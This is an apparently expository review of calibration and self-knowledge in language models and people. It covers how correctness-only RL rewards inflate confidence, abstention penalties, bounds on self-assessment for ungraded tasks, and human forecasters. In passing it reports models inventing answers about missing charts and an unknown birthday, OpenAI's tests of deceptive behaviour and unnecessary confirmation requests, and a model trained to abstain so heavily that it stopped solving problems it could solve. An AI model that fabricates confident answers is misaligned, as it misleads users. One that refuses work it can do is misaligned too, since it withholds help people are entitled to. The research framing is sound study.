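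A general sense of competence is less useful when ability is uneven. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of algebra problems and 35% of contract-drafting tasks, and states 65% confidence on both. Its average confidence is right over an equal mix of the two, but it is 30 points too low on algebra and 30 points too high on contracts. If further training improves only its algebra, no single confidence level can stay accurate for both.

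### What right-or-wrong rewards do to calibration

Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. If nothing in the training text reveals someone's birthday, the best forecast spreads its probability over all the dates. That forecast is calibrated, since a date given a 1 in 365 chance is right about that often. But when the model generates text from the forecast, it produces one specific date, which is almost certainly wrong, and pretraining never penalises that error.

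Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern. A calibrated model that has only been pretrained should have an error rate on these facts at least roughly as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so real error rates may be higher.

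The best-known evidence that later training disturbs calibration is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), in plots that Kalai and colleagues reprint. The plots compare the probability GPT-4 gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. The plots show the probability of the letters A to D, which can differ from the confidence a model states when asked. They also don't separate the effect of right-or-wrong rewards from that of the other feedback in GPT-4's training.

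Damani and colleagues isolate the effect of training on correctness alone by comparing the same model's stated confidence before and after that training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (trained): accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% |
| HotpotQA (trained): expected calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Six other sets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% |
| Six other sets: expected calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 |

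Calibration improved on the questions used for training and worsened elsewhere, although confidence rose in both groups. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the calibration error, so before training it was no higher than about 93% in either group. After training it was close to 100%. On HotpotQA accuracy rose faster than confidence, which narrowed the gap, while on the other sets only confidence rose. A developer who measured calibration on the trained task alone would have seen the improvement and missed the decline elsewhere.

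Training on mathematics gave a similar result. Calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.39 to 0.26, but AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.47, so the model's confidence ranked its answers slightly worse than chance. Outside mathematics, the Brier score rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to three other small models and eight reward rules. Each model stated a confidence with every answer. Rewarding correctness alone generally produced the most overconfidence, except in one model that often broke the required answer format, which lowered its measured accuracy.

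A right-or-wrong reward ignores stated confidence, so it penalizes neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. Hathidara's household agent, for example, was about as badly calibrated after such training as before it. These results suggest that the reward does not control stated confidence, and that in practice confidence usually stays too high or drifts higher. It is still unclear why it drifts upwards, since the reward favours neither direction.

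### Answering with nothing to go on

Misjudgement is easiest to demonstrate when the tester removes something the task requires. A model can't read a value off a chart if the prompt contains no chart, so a specific answer is unwarranted even if it happens to be right. The tester doesn't need an expert to recognise this.

OpenAI has used such a test. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* records that the August 2025 video included a comparison labelled "CharXiv missing image", after a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. On the same slide, the bar for a deception rate of 47.4% was about three times as high as the bar for 50%, so the slide is a poor source for how often each model invented a reading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* reports that the company ran the tests of deceptive behaviour from its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on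 the newer model and added two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, one of which was asking for unnecessary confirmation.

Ordinary training could easily lead a model to invent readings of missing images. Nearly every training question about an image presumably comes with the image, so a model rarely gains anything by checking that it is there. If an image were missing, a right-or-wrong grader would reward a lucky guess but not a response that pointed out the missing image.

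In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to give a date only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. Given the instruction, each date amounted to a claim to know. At most one of them could have been right, so the three answers together showed that the model didn't know, which no single answer would have shown. This was one question put to one model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

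### Rewarding abstention directly

One reply is that trainers can reward models for saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain.

If a right answer earns 1 point, deducting L points for an error creates the same incentive as giving L/(1 + L) points for abstaining and nothing for an error. A penalty of 3 points corresponds to 0.75 points for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

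In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models. They also tested a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers and non-answers in the table follow from the published scores, to within rounding.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, rule not stated | 71% | 49% | 49% | 37% |
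| Wrong, rule not stated | 28% | 44% | 47% | 30% |
| No answer, rule not stated | 1% | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Score with penalty of 1, rule not stated | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Score with penalty of 1, rule stated | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Score with penalty of 1, rule stated, with check | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy by 12 points, but it left a third of the questions unanswered, so even a penalty of 1 puts it slightly ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4. Every model scored higher when told the rule, so each could use some information about its own uncertainty that it had not been using. The consistency check raised scores further, but it lowered every model's plain accuracy (GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42), so a developer competing on accuracy would have reason to leave it out.

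The models did not adjust enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher. These experiments changed only the prompt, and training on such penalties might work better.

Training can also make a model give up too often. Tan and colleagues tried a reward that penalized misjudged confidence so heavily that a model did best to give up on any question it had less than an even chance of getting right. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the source passages removed, their 3-billion-parameter model became selective, as one would hope. Compared with training on correctness alone, its accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, where training on correctness had given accuracies between 39% and 53%, accuracy fell to almost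 zero at every level of difficulty, because the model had stopped giving right answers even to problems it was able to solve.

Abstention also suits short questions, which a model can either answer or decline, better than long tasks. A forty-page report may be sound except for one invented figure, and declining to write it would lose the rest. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how serious an error would be, so a model that has learned to follow a stated confidence threshold still has to guess the right one in ordinary use.

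The most serious gap concerns tasks that nobody grades, because training can penalize a wrong answer only if someone establishes that it was wrong. Suppose a trainer wants a model to be careful about merger strategy but can't tell good advice from bad. The trainer can give a fixed reward a for any advice and a fixed reward b for any abstention. If a is larger, the model should always advise, and if b is larger, it should always decline. Neither reward depends on the probability p that the advice is good, so no choice of a and b can teach the model to decline only when p is low. A high b would also make the model refuse work that it does well, and training would not penalize that error either.

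Rewarding a model for abstaining can therefore directly correct its self-assessment only on questions where a grader could already have corrected its answers. On other questions, the correction has to transfer from the graded ones. A model that learned to say "I don't know" about birthdays would have to recognise the same lack of knowledge in a question about a merger, even though it was never rewarded for abstaining there.

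## What can be inferred about a region that was never scored

A simple argument seems to show that a system's self-assessment cannot be accurate on tasks where training never corrected it, because the feedback it received concerned other tasks and so gave it no evidence about how well it would do on these.

### Two agents with the same record

Suppose two agents went through the same training. On each task, they had the same result, stated the same confidence, and got the same task feedback and report feedback. Neither got feedback on moving payroll records into a particular new database. If each tried that job many times, the first would succeed 90% of the time and the second 10%.

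If each agent estimates its chance of success from the feedback record alone, both must give the same number. An answer of 0.9 is right for the first agent and 0.8 too high for the second, while an answer of 0.5 is off by 0.4 for both. No answer can bring both errors below 0.4, because the two errors always add up to at least 0.8.

In general, if two agents with the same record have success rates a and b, then any report r satisfies

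|r − a| + |r − b| ≥ |a − b|,

so the larger of the two errors is at least half the difference, |a − b|/2. Choosing the report at random doesn't help, since the same inequality holds for the average errors. Nor does good calibration elsewhere. Both agents could be perfectly calibrated on every task that training scored, and the bound for the payroll job would still be 0.4.

If half of all agents with this record were like the first and half were like the second, a report of 0.5 from each agent would be calibrated. But like Agent A's constant 0.8, it would not help anyone choose between them.

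### Wolpert's results on unseen cases

Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) presents one of the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which concerns error on cases outside the training set. Roughly, if each answer counts only as right or wrong, then for any two learning algorithms, each does better than the other on unseen cases in equally many possible worlds.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as an example. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tried six kinds, and all were bad. The other two could each be good or bad, which gives four combinations. Whatever the learner predicts about them, it is completely right in one combination, half right in two and completely wrong in one. Averaged over the four combinations, its error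 is one half, the same as for tossing a coin. The example describes a capability map with two unscored regions if each kind of oatmeal stands for a kind of task and "good" means the agent would succeed at it.

Critics object that this average treats the four combinations as equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this assumption makes the training data worthless as evidence. Even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) replies that he uses the assumption to show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is applied to, and that he never meant the assumption to describe the world. Justifying a particular algorithm requires saying which worlds are more likely, not just that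 some are.

The two-agent argument avoids this dispute because it involves no averaging and requires only that both agents could exist. But it proves less, because it doesn't show that such pairs are common. If agents with the same record nearly always have similar success rates on payroll jobs, a report based on the record will nearly always be close to the true rate.

An assumption about which agents are possible therefore lowers the bound. Suppose that agents with a certain record on other database jobs always succeed at between 60% and 90% of payroll jobs. A report of 0.75 is then off by at most 0.15. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend thinking of many standard learning algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a model that limits what could be true. On this view, any guarantee of an algorithm's performance is relative to that model.

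Choosing a method by testing it also involves an assumption. Suppose a developer has two ways of getting confidence estimates from a model and keeps the one that did better on withheld topics. Wolpert's theorem implies that keeping the worse one would give better results on unseen cases in as many possible worlds as keeping the better one would. Wolpert notes that nobody has formalised the assumption that makes the usual choice sensible. For the withheld-topic experiments described earlier, the assumption is that ungraded work resembles the withheld topics.

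The theorem has an exception that matters for stated probabilities. Wolpert notes in a 1995 working paper that when the penalty is squared error, some algorithms are better than others whatever the world is like. Under that penalty, which Damani and colleagues also used, an unsure agent loses less by admitting doubt than by claiming certainty. It can lower its penalty in an unscored region just by being less sure, but this doesn't help it tell which tasks it would fail.

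### What the record leaves out

The weak point of the two-agent argument is the condition that the report depends only on the record. If the two agents have the same tools and instructions but different success rates, they must have different weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. An agent uses its weights to produce its report, so the report can depend on them too. Together with the task, the weights also determine how likely the agent is to make each possible attempt. An agent that could work out what it would do, and whether that would succeed, would know its success rate without any feedback.

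The two agents could therefore give different reports and both be right. But each agent has to learn how to convert its internal state into a probability. It might learn this from text or from feedback on its reports about other tasks, or a researcher might train a probe on graded questions to do the conversion.

Suppose both agents have an internal signal that can be strong or weak. On graded tasks, agents succeed 90% of the time when the signal is strong and 10% when it is weak. On the payroll job, the signal is strong in the first agent and weak in the second. Applying the success rates from the graded tasks gives estimates of 90% for the first agent and 10% for the second, which are exactly right.

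The graded tasks also leave open the possibility that, on unfamiliar databases, a strong signal means only that the job looks easy, and agents with a strong signal succeed half the time. The two-agent argument then applies to the signal. Two possible relations between signal and success match on every scored task but give success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 on the payroll job, so any report based on the signal must be off by at least 0.2 under one of them.

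How accurately a system judges its abilities in an unscored region depends on whether the signal it uses has the same relation to success there as in the scored regions. Such transfer is possible but not guaranteed. It can hold for one signal and fail for another, as Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* when they trained models to predict their own accuracy.

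Some errors cannot be detected from a model's weights. Suppose a model has read only one source for the year in which a minor composer died. The source may be right or may contain a misprint, but the training text is the same either way, so the weights, the model's answer and every internal signal can be the same too. Any confidence the model reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, must then be off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, because the same answer is right in one and wrong in the other. Yax and colleagues similarly point out that models learn from text that contains errors, and that a false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one.

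This version of the argument doesn't apply to multiplication. The product of two numbers is the same in every possible world, so a model can in principle catch its mistake by calculating the product another way. How much a system can know about its own errors therefore depends partly on whether it can check the answer by reasoning.

### Value estimates for actions never tried

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn to predict the total reward that will follow each action. These predictions, called value estimates, raise the same problem when the learner has never tried the action.

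*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) studied learners that train only on a fixed set of recorded experience. The learner's neural network still estimates the value of actions missing from the data, and that estimate may be arbitrarily wrong if the data contain nothing similar.

One of their experiments comes close to the two-agent case. Two learners used the same algorithm to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and trained on the same data for a million steps. The first learner generated the data through its own actions, while the second only received it. The second performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. In another experiment, a learner trained on an expert's data soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken, because it overestimated their value.

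Estimates for untried actions can be too high or too low, but an algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimate favours those that are too high. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The chance that at least one estimate is +1 is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, so the action that looks best is almost always overrated. An agent that picks tasks by its estimated chance of success has the same problem. Its estimates might be right on average over all tasks but too high for the ones it accepts.

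A learner that can act will try an action it overrates, get less reward than expected and lower its estimate. A learner limited to fixed data can't make this correction, so Fujimoto and colleagues restrict it to actions similar to those in the data. An agent could follow the same policy by accepting only the kinds of task it has a record on. This would protect it from its overestimates, but it would never learn what else it could do.

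Trying an action doesn't always correct the estimate of its value. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses the term "corrective feedback" for the way a learner fixes its overestimates by acting on them. This works when each action immediately produces its true reward. In longer tasks, common algorithms instead adjust the estimate for one step towards the estimate for the next, which may also be wrong.

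Kumar and colleagues give the example of a tree with seven states. The learner starts at the top, goes left or right twice, and gets a reward only at one of the four states at the bottom. It passes through the top state on every run but visits each bottom state less often. While its estimates for the bottom states are wrong, it learns a wrong value for the top state on every run. In their experiments, a learner's error sometimes grew in the states it visited most.

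If an agent on a long job learns to match its confidence at the first step to its confidence at the tenth, its confidence can become consistent without becoming accurate. Making it accurate requires training on the job's actual outcome at some point.

### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

An agent could avoid false claims about unscored tasks by making no claims about them. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalizes this idea as a model of learning. For each input in a series, the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". After each "I don't know", it observes the output, possibly with noise. The whole run may fail with a small allowed probability, but otherwise every prediction must be accurate to within a set tolerance. The learner must also answer "I don't know" fewer times than a fixed limit.

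The main example is a route-finding problem. Each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The learner drives one route and finds that a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. It can now deduce that a stretch with features (0, 1, 1) costs 2, although it has never driven one, because subtracting the second set of features from the first gives (0, 1, 1). It can't deduce the cost of a stretch with features (0, 0, 1).

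A learner that only fitted weights to this data might settle on (1, 1, 1). It would then estimate the cost of the best route at 14, when the true cost is 12. Because its first route costs 13, it would keep taking that route and never discover the mistake. A learner that knows what it knows would recognize that the data doesn't determine the cost of the best route, so it would try the route and learn its true cost.

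In the simplest version, the learner applies a test much like the two-agent argument to every new case. It keeps all the hypotheses that fit its record, predicts if they all agree on the new case, and answers "I don't know" if any two disagree. A learner can therefore know some things about cases it has never tried, as long as the truth is among the hypotheses it started with. In the route example, the learner assumed that cost was a weighted sum. If that is false, its deduction about (0, 1, 1) may be wrong.

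The price of this reliability is the number of abstentions. With N hypotheses and no noise, the learner abstains at most N − 1 times, because each observation after an "I don't know" rules out at least one hypothesis. Learning a success rate takes longer, because each trial shows only a success or a failure. To get within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to abstain

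(1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

times. For an estimate within 0.1 of the true rate with 95% probability, this comes to 185 trials of one kind of task. Reducing the tolerance to 0.05 raises it to 738.

A learner that must avoid every mistake can need to abstain many times, even when a learner allowed to guess would make only a few mistakes. Suppose 40 yes-or-no conditions might affect an agent's success, such as whether the old database has documentation, and the agent succeeds only when all the conditions in some unknown subset hold. A learner allowed to guess can predict failure whenever it is unsure, and it will be wrong at most 41 times. A learner that must abstain whenever it is unsure could have to do so on the order of 2²⁰ times, or about a million.

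In an unscored region, the learner never sees the answer after it says "I don't know". Its set of hypotheses doesn't shrink, so it abstains whenever the same question recurs. An agent like this would make no false claims about its merger advice, but it would never learn that the advice was good.

### Which way the errors go

The two-agent bound gives the size of an error but not its direction. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe a process that produces underestimates, which they call the hot stove effect. Learners tend to repeat what worked and avoid what failed, so they miss options that at first seemed worse than they are. The effect is strongest for new or risky options.

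Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of both payroll jobs and tax filings, but its first few results lead it to estimate 40% for payroll and 90% for tax. It accepts only jobs on which it expects to succeed more than half the time. It keeps filing taxes, and the results bring that estimate down to 70%, but it declines every payroll job, so its estimate of 40% never changes.

An agent can form a biased belief about a task without avoiding it completely. In an example from *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner samples an option whose true average payoff is 0. It takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, it is −2/3, because a single extra sample does little to correct a bad start. When the payoffs have a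 standard deviation of 1, the final average across all learners is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. The bias comes from how much data the learners collect, since they process it fairly, by taking a plain average.

The bias reverses if a bad start leads to more samples instead of fewer. A developer who ran extra trials only where a model looked weak would therefore tend to overestimate its ability. Denrell also considers ideal Bayesian learners, who take sample size into account. Their estimates are right on average, but most still end up too low.

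The hot stove effect would make agents underconfident, yet most of the language models described so far were overconfident. One reason may be that the effect depends on the agent avoiding tasks, and a model in training usually has no reason to avoid them. Trainers choose the tasks, and under a right-or-wrong reward a failed attempt scores no worse than declining. A model trained this way therefore attempts tasks whether it underestimates or overestimates its ability at them. These attempts can correct its estimates only if it learns the outcomes and uses them to update its self-assessment.

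| | Outcomes update the agent's estimates | Outcomes do not update them |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is costly, so the agent avoids tasks it expects to fail | It corrects overestimates, and underestimates remain | Both remain, and the agent takes on overrated tasks and declines underrated ones |
| Failure costs nothing, so the agent attempts everything | It corrects both | Both remain, however often it tries |

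The right-hand column shows a region without feedback. Attempting tasks there does not correct the agent's estimates, so the agent keeps whatever bias it started with, and choosing tasks by those estimates still favours the overrated ones.

Developers can create settings where failure does little harm. For example, they could let the payroll agent practise on a copy of the database, including on jobs it would normally decline, and check the copy afterwards. This would reveal abilities the agent underestimates and would never discover in ordinary work. Where no safe copy exists, another option is to make learning slower or less precise. Denrell and March note that this reduces the bias, because the learner doesn't give up on an option so quickly. But the learner also stays longer with options that really are bad.

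### Whether a system has room to describe its limits

Yax and colleagues suggest that perfect self-knowledge may be impossible for a different reason, which would apply even with unlimited feedback. Suppose a system can store n bits and uses m of them for its knowledge. A complete description of the limits of that knowledge has to fit in the other n − m bits. But the description is also part of the system's knowledge, so it has to cover all n bits, including itself. They compare this to a map of the whole world that must also contain a complete drawing of itself. They offer the argument informally and think it is more useful to ask how much self-knowledge a system can have.

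Limited storage is a weaker obstacle to self-knowledge than it seems, because a short description can cover many cases. "I get multiplications wrong when both numbers have more than six digits" applies to an unlimited number of questions. Complete self-description is also possible in principle, since programmers have written programs that print their own full source code. And a system can record that it knows a fact without storing the fact twice. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits to store, while recording whether the system knows it takes at most one.

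The argument is stronger for facts that follow no pattern, because no short rule separates the ones a model knows from the ones it doesn't. Even then, a model may not need a stored list of what it knows, because it could try to recall a fact when asked and notice whether the attempt fails. But a model may not do this even when the prompt asks for an answer only if it knows. Given such a prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person.

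A map of a system's abilities can also be useful without being complete. Suppose a system sorts its work into 10,000 kinds of task and stores its success rate on each to the nearest ten percentage points. Each entry has eleven possible values and needs about 3.5 bits, so the whole map takes up about 4 kilobytes. A model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each, the precision that Yax and colleagues used, takes up 3.5 gigabytes, nearly a million times as much.

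A coarse map loses some information. Suppose one of the 10,000 kinds is payroll jobs, and the agent succeeds at 95% of those with clean records and 35% of those with messy ones. If the two are equally common, the map's entry would be about 0.65. Under contracts that pay $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, an agent with this map accepts every job and makes an average of 30 cents per job. An agent that could tell clean records from messy ones would accept only the clean jobs and average 45 cents per job offered, including those it declined. The coarse map captures two thirds of that possible gain.

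Filling in the map is much harder than storing it. At 185 graded trials for each kind of task, the 10,000 entries would take 1.85 million trials. More trials would not help for kinds of task that nobody can grade. Those entries would have to be inferred from graded tasks, using an assumption about transfer.

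## Human self-assessment with and without feedback

Some people learn within a day whether a judgement was right, while others rarely find out. Comparing the two groups gives evidence on how years of feedback affect self-assessment.

### Weather forecasters and physicians

The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965 (*Probability Forecasting in Meteorology*, 1984). A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain soon sees whether it rained. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) found that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. In nearly 25,000 forecasts made in Chicago over four years, the frequency of rain stayed close to the stated probability, whether that probability was low or high.

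Forecasters also did well on a less familiar task. In the experiment in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974), forecasters gave a range for the day's highest or lowest temperature and the probability that the true value would fall inside it. Their 50% ranges contained the true temperature about 45% of the time, and their 75% ranges about 73%.

Physicians did much worse in Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted in 2009). While treating outpatients, they estimated each patient's probability of pneumonia. Only about 20% of the patients they gave a nearly 90% chance of pneumonia had it. Even so, the physicians responded sensibly to how strongly each symptom pointed to the disease. Like Agent B in the first section, they had useful information but gave inaccurate probabilities.

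Feedback is one plausible reason for the difference, since a patient who recovers at home may never come back to show whether the diagnosis was right. But the two professions differ in other ways:

- Forecasters state probabilities every working day, while physicians mostly make decisions about treatment.
- The Weather Service also produces statistical forecasts, which its staff can consult.
- Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so a physician's high number may partly express caution.
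- Pneumonia is much rarer among people with a cough than rain is in Chicago.

A high probability of disease is hard to justify when the disease is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 coughing patients have pneumonia, and a symptom appears in 90% of those with the disease and 10% of the rest. It then appears in 27 patients with pneumonia and 97 without, so a patient with the symptom has only a 22% chance of pneumonia. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead report, however, that the physicians appeared to use base rates correctly, which counts against rarity as the main explanation.

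The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* adds expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers to the groups that get regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence. This strengthens the case that feedback improves calibration, but badly calibrated oddsmakers lose money and may leave the profession, so the ones available to study could be those who were well calibrated from the start.

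### Training people to be calibrated

An experimenter can supply the feedback directly. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) put people through 11 sessions of 200 questions each. For each question, participants chose one of two answers and stated a probability, from 0.5 to 1, that the choice was right. After each session, they got report feedback in the form of a detailed summary of their calibration. The trainers never told them the right answer to any question, so nobody could improve by memorising facts.

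Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The gain carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) infer from the speed of the improvement that people had learned simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. Someone who discovers that their "90%" answers are right 75% of the time can write 75% instead. This works only while the questions stay about as hard. On an easier test, where the original 90% would have been accurate, the same adjustment makes the person underconfident.

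A later test suggests that the training had this limitation. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared 15 of the trained participants, between three months and a year after their training, with 12 untrained people and eight experts who knew the research on overconfidence, including themselves. Everyone answered 500 questions about which of two cities was larger or farther away, or which of two events came first. Because each question compared two quantities, the experimenters could define harder questions in advance as those with closer quantities.

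| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Overconfidence | +0.057 | −0.029 | −0.068 |
| Mean squared calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with certainty | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had less than half the calibration error of the untrained group. The last row shows sensitivity, which is the rise in average confidence from hard to easy questions divided by the rise in accuracy, so a perfect judge would score 1. Participants overall answered 57.8% of the hard questions and 81.4% of the easy ones correctly, so with a sensitivity of 0.30, their confidence would rise by about 7 percentage points when it should rise by nearly 24. The trained group was no better than the untrained group in sensitivity.

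Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledge that this casts doubt on the trained group's advantage. People who barely adjust for difficulty will be well calibrated at one level of difficulty and badly calibrated at others. The trained participants got about two thirds of the questions right both in this test and at the end of their training, so they may just have been lucky in the test they received.

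All eight experts were underconfident overall. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff think the experts overcorrected because they had read so much about overconfidence. The experts adjusted their confidence better for difficulty, but they also knew more of the answers, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff couldn't say how they themselves had made the adjustment.

Hathidara's household agent likewise improved largely by learning its overall success rate.

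### Seeing outcomes

Someone who sees the result of every attempt could work out how often their confidence was justified. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, tested whether people do this. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received either the outcomes alone or one of three kinds of analysis of their performance. Feedback on calibration improved their calibration in one step, while the outcomes alone had very little effect. This contrast resembles the one between report feedback and task feedback. However, the study covered only four sessions, and professional forecasters see outcomes for years.

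Feedback can also improve resolution, which is how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Baranski and Petrusic found this improvement on difficult visual comparisons when they told people after each trial whether they had been right.

Outcomes also matter in theory, because without them even someone with reasonable confidence can expect to be miscalibrated. Suppose you have to judge 100 distances between cities, and all your answers depend on the same mental map. You think the map is equally likely to be good, in which case you will get 90 right, or useless, in which case you will get 50 right. The reasonable confidence for each answer is then 70%. But you will get either 90 or 50 right, so you expect to be miscalibrated by 20 points, without knowing in which direction. If you learn each outcome as you go, you soon discover which kind of map you have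 and can adjust your confidence.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, state the general result that an assessor who knows all the earlier outcomes always expects to be calibrated. If the assessor does not learn the outcomes and the order of the questions makes no difference, they expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Where tasks have not been scored, the events are often not independent in this sense, because success on every task may depend on the same untested skill. A payroll agent that is unsure whether it understands a new database has the same problem as a person who is unsure whether their map is accurate.

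### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished domains by how well people can learn from experience in them. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), feedback is accurate and reliable in a "kind" domain and absent or biased in a "wicked" one. Hogarth's example of a kind domain is meteorology.

A later paper by Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer defines an environment as kind if the setting where people learn closely matches the setting where they apply what they learned, and wicked if it doesn't (abstract quoted in Brooker, 2019, *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*). By this definition, an environment with perfect feedback on every practice task is still wicked if the real work is different. In the hot stove effect, the learner's own choices create such a mismatch.

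Biased feedback can be worse than none. Hogarth describes an early twentieth-century physician who felt hospital patients' tongues to predict which of them would develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease with his unwashed hands. Each success would have increased his confidence in a worthless method.

People can also lack feedback on work they have just finished and can examine freely. Caputo and Dunning (2005) studied errors of omission, which are solutions a person could have found but didn't. In one task, people searched a grid of letters for words. Their ratings of their own performance depended on how many words they had found, but hardly on how many they had missed. When the experimenters showed them the words they had missed, their ratings became more accurate.

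Suppose two people each find 20 words, one in a grid that contains 40 and the other in a grid that contains 200. The first did much better, but each sees only a list of 20 words. As Caputo and Dunning put it, in a passage quoted in The Psychologist, "it is difficult to know all the alternative solutions they could have arrived at". They conceded that their own study must have had room for improvements they didn't know of.

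An agent that reviews its list of risks in a contract can check each item for errors, but the list contains no sign of the risks it overlooked. This obstacle comes from the task and has little to do with human vanity, so it should affect artificial systems too. Dunning's review *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2011) places such overlooked items among the "unknown unknowns". It adds that false beliefs about a subject can hide ignorance, as can "reach-around" knowledge, general knowledge that seems relevant to an unfamiliar question.

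### The Dunning–Kruger effect

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that judging an answer often takes the same skill as producing it. Someone with a poor grasp of grammar makes mistakes and fails to recognise them. In their tests of humour, grammar and logic, people in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd.

Yarkoni (2010) stresses in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn’t* that poor performers didn't usually rate themselves above the best performers. Dunning, interviewed in Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do*, says that the effect is about people at the bottom not knowing they are there, and that it doesn't include the underconfidence of highly skilled people.

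The main objection is statistical. Suppose everyone, skilled or not, has the same weak insight into their own rank and the same tendency to think themselves better than average. If a person's true percentile is P, let their estimate average

65 + 0.2 × (P − 50).

People at the 12th percentile then place themselves at about the 57th, and people at the 88th place themselves at about the 73rd. The bottom group overestimates itself by 45 points and the top group underestimates itself by only 15, although the formula includes no special defect for either group. Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, in which people who are extreme on one of two weakly related measures tend to be less extreme on the other. The rest comes from people's general tendency to rate themselves above average.

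Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for two patterns that the simple formula would not produce. If less able people had less insight, their estimates should be more scattered around the trend, or the trend should be flatter at the bottom of the scale. Neither pattern appeared to any notable degree among 929 people who estimated their own intelligence and took a reasoning test.

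Even if the objection is correct, people still misjudge their abilities. A person at the 12th percentile who claims the 62nd is badly wrong, whatever the cause, and people's estimates correlate only weakly with their scores. But the graph of group averages can't establish that lack of skill causes lack of insight.

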